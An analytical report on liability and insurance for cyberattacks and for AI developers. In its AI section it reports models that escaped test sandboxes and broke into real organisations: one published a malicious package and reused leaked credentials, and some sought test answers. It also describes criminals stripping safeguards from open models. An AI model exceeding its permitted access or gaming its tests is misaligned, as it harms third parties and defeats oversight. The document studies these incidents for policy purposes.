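Many economists would hold the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, liable for the loss. Suppose a vendor sells accounting software to 5,000 businesses, and a flaw in it will cost each of them an expected USD 1,000. A customer could protect itself only by spending USD 1,500, for example on separating the software from the rest of its network, and no customer would spend that to save USD 1,000. The vendor is the least-cost avoider because it could fix the flaw for USD 2 million.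 The fix would prevent USD 5 million in expected losses, for a net gain of USD 3 million.

Without liability, the vendor would pay USD 2 million and gain little, because customers can't see the quality of its code. If customers could recover a share r of their losses, the fix would save the vendor that share of USD 5 million. The vendor therefore fixes the flaw if:

r × USD 5 million > USD 2 million, or r > 40%

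The threshold is the same under both standards, because the fix prevents the same USD 5 million of harm. But under negligence, customers must show that the vendor left out a reasonable precaution, which outsiders can rarely see. Strict liability removes this requirement, but it makes the vendor pay even for attacks that no reasonable fix would have stopped.

A fix also protects only the customers who install it. If the vendor had to compensate customers who ignored an update for months, customers would have less reason to patch, so courts often reduce damages when the victim was also at fault.

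### Why victims recover less than they lose

Several small obstacles can together remove most of a vendor's liability. If 80% of the customers find out how the attackers got in and sue, 70% of those prove it, and the winners recover 70% of their losses, customers recover 39% overall. That is too little to make the vendor fix the flaw. The vendor's own legal bills give it more reason to do so. If it expected to spend USD 500,000 on its defence, the threshold for fixing the flaw would fall to 30%.

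Causation may become harder to prove as attacks multiply. If criminals steal a person's details from three similar firms in one year and somebody then takes out a loan in that person's name, each firm has about a one in three chance of being the source. A civil claimant generally has to show that a firm more likely than not caused the loss, so all three firms could escape liability.

Software contracts often limit damages to the fees that the customer has paid. If each of the 5,000 customers pays USD 300 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, the vendor would owe at most USD 1.5 million, even if every customer sued and won. It would still save money by leaving the flaw unfixed.

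Insolvency has a similar effect. The expected loss of USD 5 million might come from a 10% chance of one attack that costs customers USD 50 million in total. A vendor with assets of USD 15 million could not pay more than that, so its expected cost from leaving the flaw unfixed is at most USD 1.5 million. Liability insurance would compensate more of the victims, but would restore the vendor's incentive to fix the flaw only if the insurer charged less for repaired software. Insurers have not shown that they can match premiums to security that precisely.

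### Suing the hacked firm

The payroll bureau would need more pressure than the software vendor. A monitoring service would cost the bureau USD 750 a year more than it saves, so the bureau would buy it only if clients and their employees could recover at least 60% of their losses.

People whose data has been stolen seldom get close to full compensation. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), a paper on European law, notes that monetary damage can be difficult to prove after a breach. *Breached and Denied* (Pang and Vance, 2025) describes how the hotel company Marriott used this difficulty to defend itself against a class action over its 2018 breach, which affected more than 130 million people. Marriott argued that the case should not proceed because nobody could demonstrate economic harm.

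California avoids the problem with fixed damages. Since 2020, its residents have been able to claim USD 100 to 750 each when a business's inadequate security exposes their unencrypted data. A breach of 10,000 records could cost a firm USD 1 million to 7.5 million. As of March 2025, no other state's comprehensive privacy law let individuals sue, according to *US Data Privacy Litigation* (2025) by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The California law mainly covers firms with revenue above USD 25 million or data on at least 100,000 Californians, so it would probably not apply to a bureau with 30 staff.

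In *Impact of California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) on Data Breaches Reporting*, Acquah, Ganapati and Choi (2024) examined 3,702 breach notices filed in California between 2012 and 2023. They concluded that breaches fell somewhat after the law took effect and that reporting improved. But they ran no statistical tests and did not compare California with other states. The law also took effect just as the pandemic sent many employees home and ransomware surged, so the trends are weak evidence of the effect of the law's right to sue.

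Lawsuits have become common all the same. More than 3,000 data-breach class actions reached US federal courts in 2025, according to *Never Too Small, Part 2*, by the research firm Forrester. The law firm Duane Morris counted more than 1,800 data privacy class actions, up by over a quarter in a year. Shareholder suits over breaches were relatively rare for most of 2025, according to The D&O Diary's *Two Tech Companies Hit with Data Breach Related Securities Suits* (2025), but then the e-commerce company Coupang and the security company F5 were sued within a week of each other.

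Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that lawsuits over data breaches make firms safer. They describe how victims learned of breaches through notification laws and sued, and how insurers then began to sell cover for the legal costs. In a 2015 study they cite, the average breached firm spent USD 1.07 million on legal costs, more than the USD 990,000 it spent on detecting and investigating the breach. At the time, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, not on security. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules that apply before an incident are likely to change behaviour much. Their account of pricing agrees with Ning's evidence, but they give little weight to the security controls that insurers required for cover after 2020.

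### What breach notification laws changed

In 2002 California enacted the first law requiring firms to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and by 2018 every US state had such a law. These laws can reduce harm by letting victims protect their accounts, or by making firms invest in security to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Only the effect on firms' security is evidence that legal pressure improves defence.

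Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to compare states before and after they adopted a disclosure law. They found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. An early draft put the fall at about 2%, according to Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, so the estimate depends on the data and method. The published paper attributes up to 35% of known identity thefts to corporate breaches. If the laws reduced only those thefts, they prevented at least one in six of them. The data can't show whether the fall came from actions by firms or by victims.

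*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tracks the server software of 213,810 companies and compares firms based in California with firms elsewhere, before and after the 2002 law. Web servers often report their software version when a browser requests a page, and the study uses replies that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, has saved for years. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so software age is relevant to security.

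The law led Californian firms to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. In one estimate the difference was 0.33 months, or 1.7%, which implies that the typical server's software was about 19 months old and that the law made it about ten days newer. That would do little to hinder an attacker who exploits a flaw within days of its disclosure. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the law also covered firms outside California with customers there, and any improvement in their security would shrink the measured difference.

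Later research suggests that the details of a law matter. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used FTC data going back to 2000 and built a comparison for each state from a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path before the law changed. The estimated effects on identity theft reports were:

| Provision | Change in reports |
|---|---|
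| Firms must notify a state regulator | About −10% |
| The duty to notify also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −3% to −5% |
| Victims may sue | −3% to −5% |
| Firms must notify even if they judge the risk of harm to be low | About +5% |

Regulators seem to achieve more than private lawsuits do, probably because a regulator can investigate a breach that cost each victim too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Kesari also attributes the weak effect of private suits to the difficulty of proving harm. But the figures count only reported identity thefts. A notice about a minor breach may prompt people to check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, which could explain some of the 5% rise in the last row.

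Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no later fall in the misuse of stolen data. Their estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant reduction in breaches at firms subject to the laws. These firms were also more likely to appoint technology executives and repair weak internal controls. Both studies compare firms or states that came under a law at different times. Notification laws also reveal breaches that firms would once have kept quiet, so the recorded number can hold steady while the true number falls. This makes the null result less conclusive, though it isn't evidence that the positive result is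 right.

Customers may keep buying from a firm after a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied revenue at 302 stores around the disclosure of a large breach and found no decline. The study covers only one retailer, but its result matters because disclosure was supposed to discipline firms mainly through lost sales.

### Whether legal pressure raises security spending

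Several studies do find that firms spend more on cybersecurity when they must disclose breaches. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that firms became more likely to increase their investment after their state passed a disclosure law. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that the increase came from firms in states with stricter laws and firms at greater risk of a breach. It also finds that company insiders made larger profits from selling shares once firms had to disclose breaches, mainly at risky firms and those that did not invest more.

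Firms can also prepare to pay for a breach instead of preventing one. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that disclosure laws led companies to hold more cash. The insured firms in Oyima-Antseleve's work similarly held more cash when a breach became more likely.

European data protection law carries larger penalties, and it applies to American companies that handle Europeans' data. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, summarises a study that compared American firms by their exposure to the law. Exposed firms invested more in data protection and were less likely to suffer breaches, which kept up to 34 million records a year from leaking and saved the firms USD 205 million to 561 million annually. Their market value fell by USD 42 billion to 76 billion in the week the law became enforceable. The annual saving would be worth only about USD 4 billion to 11 billion at a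 5% discount rate, even if it lasted forever. This comparison is biased against the law, because the fall in value partly reflects slower sales under its privacy rules, and the saving leaves out the benefit to people whose records stayed private.

In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) matched 338 incidents at listed American companies with similar companies that had no incident, and followed both groups for a year before and after. Firms that suffered data breaches increased their operating and capital spending and took on more debt and other obligations to pay for it. Ransomware victims lost earnings but did not make comparable changes to their finances. Legal pressure could explain the difference, because stolen personal data leads to notices, regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits, whereas an outage mostly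 harms the firm itself. But the increased spending may include repairs and lawyers' fees, which company accounts do not separate from better security.

### How the threat of lawsuits hides evidence

After a break-in, investigators work out how the criminals got in and how to stop them next time. A written report of their findings would help the firm, its insurer and other firms. It would also help anyone who sues the firm, so the firm's lawyers try to keep it confidential. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit. If the lawyer hires the investigators, these protections may cover their work.

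*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. Many lawyers had become more cautious after American courts refused to protect investigators' reports from disclosure, including one on a breach at the bank Capital One. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

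Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the firm could learn the findings, and refused to give insurers anything in writing. The payroll bureau might therefore pay for an investigation that traces the break-in to its contractor's account, but have no written record of the finding when the next contractor arrives. Its insurer would pay the claim without learning that an exception to multifactor login had caused the break-in.

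The surviving reports are also a biased sample. Several lawyers said they were less likely to request a written report when a firm's security had been very poor, and more likely when criminals had got past good defences. An insurer that relied on these reports to judge which controls work would see too many failures of strong controls and too few cases in which a firm had none. This may be one reason insurers know so little about the value of the controls they require.

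Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and they deliberately sought out law firms that work with cyber insurers. Still, the lawyers had little reason to invent a habit that reflects badly on their profession. Schwarcz and colleagues propose making investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, while requiring hacked firms to disclose specified forensic facts. Firms could then learn from an attack, and victims would still have some of the evidence they need to sue.

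### Safe harbours for firms that follow a standard

Some American states offer breached firms legal protection if they had followed a recognised security standard. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a firm with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to such a standard has a defence against tort claims (claims for wrongful harm) that blame a breach on inadequate security. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Connecticut's 2021 law protects only against punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. A 2025 Texas law does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and sets lighter requirements for the smallest of them.

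A full defence can give firms a strong incentive to meet the standard. Suppose the standard requires the payroll bureau's monitoring service. Under ordinary liability, the service halves what the bureau expects to owe its clients, so the bureau buys it if they can recover at least 60% of their losses. With the safe harbour, the service removes the bureau's whole liability, so the bureau buys it if they can recover at least 30%. The clients then bear the remaining USD 1,250 a year of expected losses.

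The benefit disappears if victims rarely recover anything, because the bureau then gains little from protection against their lawsuits. Protection against punitive damages alone is worth even less. A fixed standard also gives a firm no legal reason to exceed it, which matters when attackers' methods change faster than the standard. However, a firm must be able to prove what it did to use the defence, so a safe harbour encourages firms to keep records before an attack, whereas fear of lawsuits discourages this afterwards.

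Nobody appears to have published a study of whether these laws have changed security or the outcome of lawsuits. Researchers could test the older laws with Murciano-Goroff's method, comparing how quickly firms in Ohio and in neighbouring states updated their software before and after 2018.

### Contract limits and the CrowdStrike outage

American law gives business customers few ways to avoid the terms of a software contract. Many courts apply the economic loss rule, which generally keeps a party to a contract from suing in tort for purely financial losses. Customers then have to rely on the contract, which the vendor usually wrote.

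The lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 show how much these limits matter, even though no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's lawyers said that its contract with Delta Air Lines capped its liability at single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of the USD 500 million that Delta said it had lost. Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and in May 2025 the judge allowed it to pursue claims including gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. This claim matters because, under Georgia law, a liability cap generally does not protect a company from its own gross negligence.

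Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case, ruling that federal airline law overrode their state-law claims. These cases may show vendors how far their contracts protect them, but they can't show whether vendors now test updates more carefully. CrowdStrike had strong commercial reasons to improve its testing regardless of liability.

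### Europe's new rules for software makers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes producers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it reaches software from 9 December. The directive changes most of the obstacles that reduce what victims recover:

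| Obstacle | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| Proving a defect | Courts presume one if the maker withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules that guard against the harm |
| Proving causation | Courts presume it if the damage is typical of the defect, and can ease proof further in technically complex cases |
| Contract waivers | No contract can limit the maker's liability to the injured person |
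| Hackers' part in the harm | A third party's actions do not reduce the maker's liability |
| Makers outside the EU | Importers or the maker's EU representatives are also liable |
| An insolvent maker | Countries may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money |

A maker is also liable if the defect exists because it failed to supply a necessary security update when it could have. The victim's own fault, such as ignoring an available update, can reduce the damages. Insurers that have compensated a victim can take over the claim and sue the maker.

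The directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of private data. If the maker of a home storage device stopped sending updates and attackers were therefore able to wipe the owner's photographs, the owner could claim for the resulting losses, but generally could not if the attackers only copied them. The 5,000 businesses in the accounting software example could not claim under the directive, however clear the defect, and would still depend on their contracts and national law. They would benefit indirectly if the vendor sold the same code to enough consumers to make fixing it worthwhile.

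Makers can escape liability by proving that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. AI may narrow this defence, because a vendor will struggle to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if a widely available model can find it quickly. That would give vendors more reason to search their code for flaws before release, but it could be a heavy burden for small vendors. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

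The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, regulates products with digital elements instead of compensating victims. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. They file the reports through a single European platform, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026). The main requirements, including rules on secure design and the handling of flaws, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

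From then on, a claimant who shows that a product broke the act's security requirements may benefit from the directive's presumption that it was defective. The act also lets regulators fine manufacturers, even when victims can't prove their losses or never sue. If the accounting software vendor faced a possible fine of USD 10 million, it would fix the flaw once it thought the chance of being fined was above 20%, even if no customer could recover anything.

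It is too early to evaluate either law. The reporting duty is less than three months old, and the first judgments under the directive are probably years away. The reports may help researchers sooner than the court cases, because they record when a maker learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw. Researchers could compare that date with the patch's release date and check whether makers release patches faster after December 2027.

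## Liability of AI developers when their models carry out attacks

Cyberattack victims can rarely collect anything from the criminals. If an AI model helped carry out the attack, victims may try to sue its developer. How much the developer could have done to prevent the attack depends mainly on who was running the model.

| | Criminal uses a model on the developer's servers | Criminal runs a downloaded model | Developer's own test gets out of hand |
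|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented it | The developer, by refusing requests and closing accounts | The developer, but only before release | The developer and its testing partner |
| Whom the victim can sue | The developer, if the victim can trace the attack to its model | The developer in theory, but the proof is usually on the criminal's machine | The developer and perhaps the partner |
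| Who can pay | Usually the developer | Perhaps nobody, if the developer is small or abroad | The developer, short of a catastrophe |

In all three cases the hacked firm might also have kept the attacker out with ordinary security controls.

### Criminals who use a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, according to Smith (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and fraud. Anthropic chose these cases itself, and they do not show how many attackers it missed.

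One filter on the developer's servers protects every potential victim, so the developer may well be the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But the filter does less good if the criminals it blocks switch to another model. Suppose filters cost USD 10 million a year and stop attacks that would have cost victims USD 40 million. If 80% of the blocked criminals switched to a downloadable model and did the same damage, the filters would prevent USD 8 million of harm, less than they cost.

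Under current American law, victims would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent. Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer who ran the usual safety training and tests is unlikely to be liable when a criminal gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. A developer might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what other people post. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a user's crime expect this defence. The defence fits poorly if the company's own model produced the harmful material.

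A victim also has to know that a model was involved. The developer may have records that would show it, but the victim cannot demand them without knowing which developer to sue.

### Criminals who download the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it. The developer then can't see what users ask for or close their accounts, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

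Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the developer liable even if the criminal had modified the model somewhat, but the victim would still have to prove which model the criminal used. At least three companies could share the blame when a business builds an agent on an open model hosted by a cloud company, an example given in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) warns that a victim may win in court against a foreign developer and still be unable to collect.

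Liability would mostly affect whether developers publish a model at all, since they can do little afterwards. Publishing fewer models could reduce attacks, but it would also deprive defenders of models they can run on their own machines.

### Models that attacked companies during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its released products, to measure what the models could do.

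Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task.

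Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, could have prevented these incidents at little cost. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that they could have checked the internet connection beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. The filters on Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The victims also had weak security, since Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. By July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

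Only the developer could have changed how the model behaved. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. Anthropic released the version without them, which employees found "much more usable", and now calls that choice a mistake. In a negligence case, the extra exercises would be an obvious candidate for the precaution Anthropic failed to take, but the victim would have to prove that they would have prevented the break-in.

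Other developers have had similar accidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta has blamed Irregular for accidentally giving one of its models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions. A victim of that test might have to sue a government body, and governments are often immune from lawsuits.

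### Suing over an attack that nobody intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows victims to sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers who advise companies on such cases, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that a company could be reckless if it disables safeguards and leaves a capable model with a route to outside networks. However, under the provision they rely on, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. No court has decided how to establish intent when a model made the choice.

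Their closest precedent is a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, whereas Anthropic thought its test environment was sealed off.

Negligence fits these accidents better, as a Mondaq commentary on the OpenAI case argues. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm that a stranger caused by carelessness. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes that courts should allow claims for such losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The victim could then put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

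California's Assembly Bill 316 already prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. The company can still argue that it did not cause the injury or that others share the responsibility.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law group, filed the first lawsuit over one of these break-ins when it sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, and it wants an order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, has said he has no plans to sue. A court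 order could change how developers run tests even when the damages would be small, but the group must first show that it has standing to sue.

### What lawmakers have imposed so far

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in because the incident-reporting duty covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes safety tests of this kind.

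The penalties are also small. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports a maximum of USD 1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over USD 1 billion in damage. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have made developers liable for some harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Several proposals in Congress go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take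 against third parties, as happened in the 2026 break-ins. It has sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A Senate draft from September would instead combine a duty of care for AI firms with a ban on separate state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

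The European Union considered an AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The European Commission withdrew it, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press. The EU's new product liability rules do not help companies, so a European firm hacked by an AI model has to rely on its contracts and national law.

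### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as American courts do to activities they call abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that following best practice isn't enough while nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to go this far if they regard AI as socially useful. The legal scholar Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability makes customers pay, through higher prices, for insurance that many victims already have. His argument is strongest for injuries that health insurance covers and weaker for cyberattacks, since only about one in ten small firms has cyber insurance.

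Strict liability alone doesn't help with harm so large that it would bankrupt the developer. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Each near miss would cost the developer:

extra damages = harm from the catastrophe / near misses expected per catastrophe

If a catastrophe would cost USD 1 trillion and 1,000 near misses happen for each catastrophe, the developer would pay an extra USD 1 billion per near miss. Over time, these payments add up to the full expected harm. If only ten near misses happen per catastrophe, the extra payment would be USD 100 billion per near miss, which few developers could afford. Weil accepts that his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

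The 2026 break-ins suggest that small accidents of this type are fairly common. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, and after finding it the company searched some 481 million transcripts for more. A developer facing USD 1 billion for each discovery would have good reason not to look, so Weil's proposal would need a strong duty to search and report, which S.B. 53 doesn't provide.

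Courts would also have to estimate the size and probability of a catastrophe that never happened. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a break-in cost its victims USD 2 million, punitive damages would usually be less than USD 20 million.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, starts from the law on nuclear accidents. He proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to buy insurance up to the cap.

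Even without a cap on liability, bankruptcy limits what developers pay. Suppose a developer has USD 50 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing USD 300 billion in harm. With unlimited liability and no insurance, it expects to pay USD 50 million a year. If the law caps liability at USD 200 billion and requires the developer to insure the full amount, an accurate premium would be at least USD 200 million a year. It would then have a much stronger reason to take care, provided the premium falls when the developer becomes safer.

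Trout gives two further reasons to make insurance compulsory. First, the developers who move fastest are probably those who most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them face the cost early. Second, insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so they would not compete by relaxing what they require of developers. Making one party liable simplifies lawsuits and lets insurers concentrate their capacity on that party.

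The main obstacle is the amount of cover, since USD 200 billion is more than twelve times a year's global cyber premiums. Trout expects governments to step in for losses that nobody can insure. Weil opposes a cap because he sees liability mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes, whereas a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims. His objection is strongest above the amount a developer could insure or pay.

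Most cyberattacks would fall outside Trout's scheme. If a criminal used a hosted model to lock the payroll bureau's files, the bureau could not claim, because USD 250,000 is far from a catastrophe. For larger incidents, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The 2026 break-ins did little damage, so a victim would have to argue that they could easily have been catastrophic. Exclusive liability would also have removed victims' claims against Irregular, leaving Anthropic and Meta to pursue it under their contracts.

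### The case that insurers would weaken liability

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability will make AI much safer, because they expect insurers to absorb it as they did with data breaches. Their argument has six premises:

1. Companies that face liability buy insurance, so insurers decide what safeguards liability produces.
2. Insurers lack good data on incidents, and past incidents are a poor guide to future ones.
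3. Insurers can't easily judge how safe a customer is, so they set premiums by size and industry.
4. Insurers don't know which safeguards work, so they can't require the right ones.
5. One failure could hit many customers, so insurers limit their cover and some companies may ignore the largest risks.
6. Insurers therefore help customers to avoid liability more than they help them to avoid harm.

The best-known reply is *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout now works for AIUC, an AI insurance company, but he did the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it.

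Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits over data breaches, but liability probably won't lead the largest AI developers to buy insurance. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover and that companies such as Google and Microsoft insure themselves through subsidiaries. A developer that pays its own claims saves money by preventing them, however well insurers can price the risk. For ordinary break-ins, the lack of insurance may therefore make liability work better than Schwarcz and Wolff expect. But it doesn't solve the problem of a catastrophe that the developer can't pay for.

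Evidence from cyber insurance supports the objection that insurers lack data. Insurers did not foresee the ransomware surge, and their claims files rarely record whether attackers used AI. Trout replies that insurers can test AI systems cheaply, which they could not do with nuclear reactors. When Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An insurer could use such figures to compare models, but could not set a premium from them without knowing how often similar situations arise in real use. Anthropic's testing before release had also given no warning of behaviour this severe.

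Ning's study of broker contracts also supports Schwarcz and Wolff on pricing, as it found that security scores barely affected small firms' premiums. Trout answers that insurers now scan their customers continuously, but nobody has published evidence that prices have followed. He also argues that crude pricing still helps, because premiums that rise with a company's size discourage risky expansion. That is true, but a premium based only on how much customers use a developer's models encourages the developer to sell less, not to make the models safer.

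Cyber insurers deal with many thousands of firms, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an insurer could afford to send engineers to each developer, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. We can't tell from the evidence on cyber insurance whether that would work.

Schwarcz and Wolff's weakest premise is that little is known about which safeguards work. Multifactor login and quick patching have good evidence behind them, and insurers did make multifactor login a common requirement. For AI, an obvious requirement is to keep the filters that Anthropic had switched off running during tests. The premise is stronger for the models' own behaviour, since Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's faulty reasoning.

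The exclusions in cyber policies suggest that insurers will not cover AI catastrophes without intervention, and Trout agrees. He wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in which they would pay premiums based on their risk and press one another to be careful. His main evidence is from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor years, which was much closer to the truth than the government's estimate of one per 20,000. Nuclear plants were also strictly regulated, so their safety record alone cannot show how much insurance helped.

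The interviews with breach lawyers, who often discouraged written reports, support the premise that the threat of lawsuits can lead companies to avoid liability instead of harm. Trout accepts this premise and recommends transparency rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that insurers gain less from hiding mistakes. Lawsuits can also encourage companies to keep records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, because a written risk assessment helps to rebut a charge of recklessness.

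The cyber evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Schwarcz and Wolff draw. It gives good reason to doubt that competing insurers will charge safer developers lower premiums. But the better studies found no clear change in security in either direction, so the evidence does not show that cyber insurance failed to improve it at all. It also does not show that liability would have no effect on a developer that pays its own claims. The rules Schwarcz and Wolff prefer, which would make companies report incidents and test their systems before harm occurs, would also help insurers.

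### Standards and audits

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the problems of cyber insurance from recurring. Trout and three other contributors work for AIUC, and several more work for insurers and brokers that would sell the policies. The contributors also include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Weil and Romanosky, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. The report sets a goal of policies that pay out billions of dollars by 2030.

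Under its plan, a specialist body writes detailed safety standards for AI agents, and accredited auditors check whether a company meets them. Insurers use the audit to decide whom to cover. They also test the AI system themselves and use the scores to help set the price, because claims data would go out of date too quickly. The plan is modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity.

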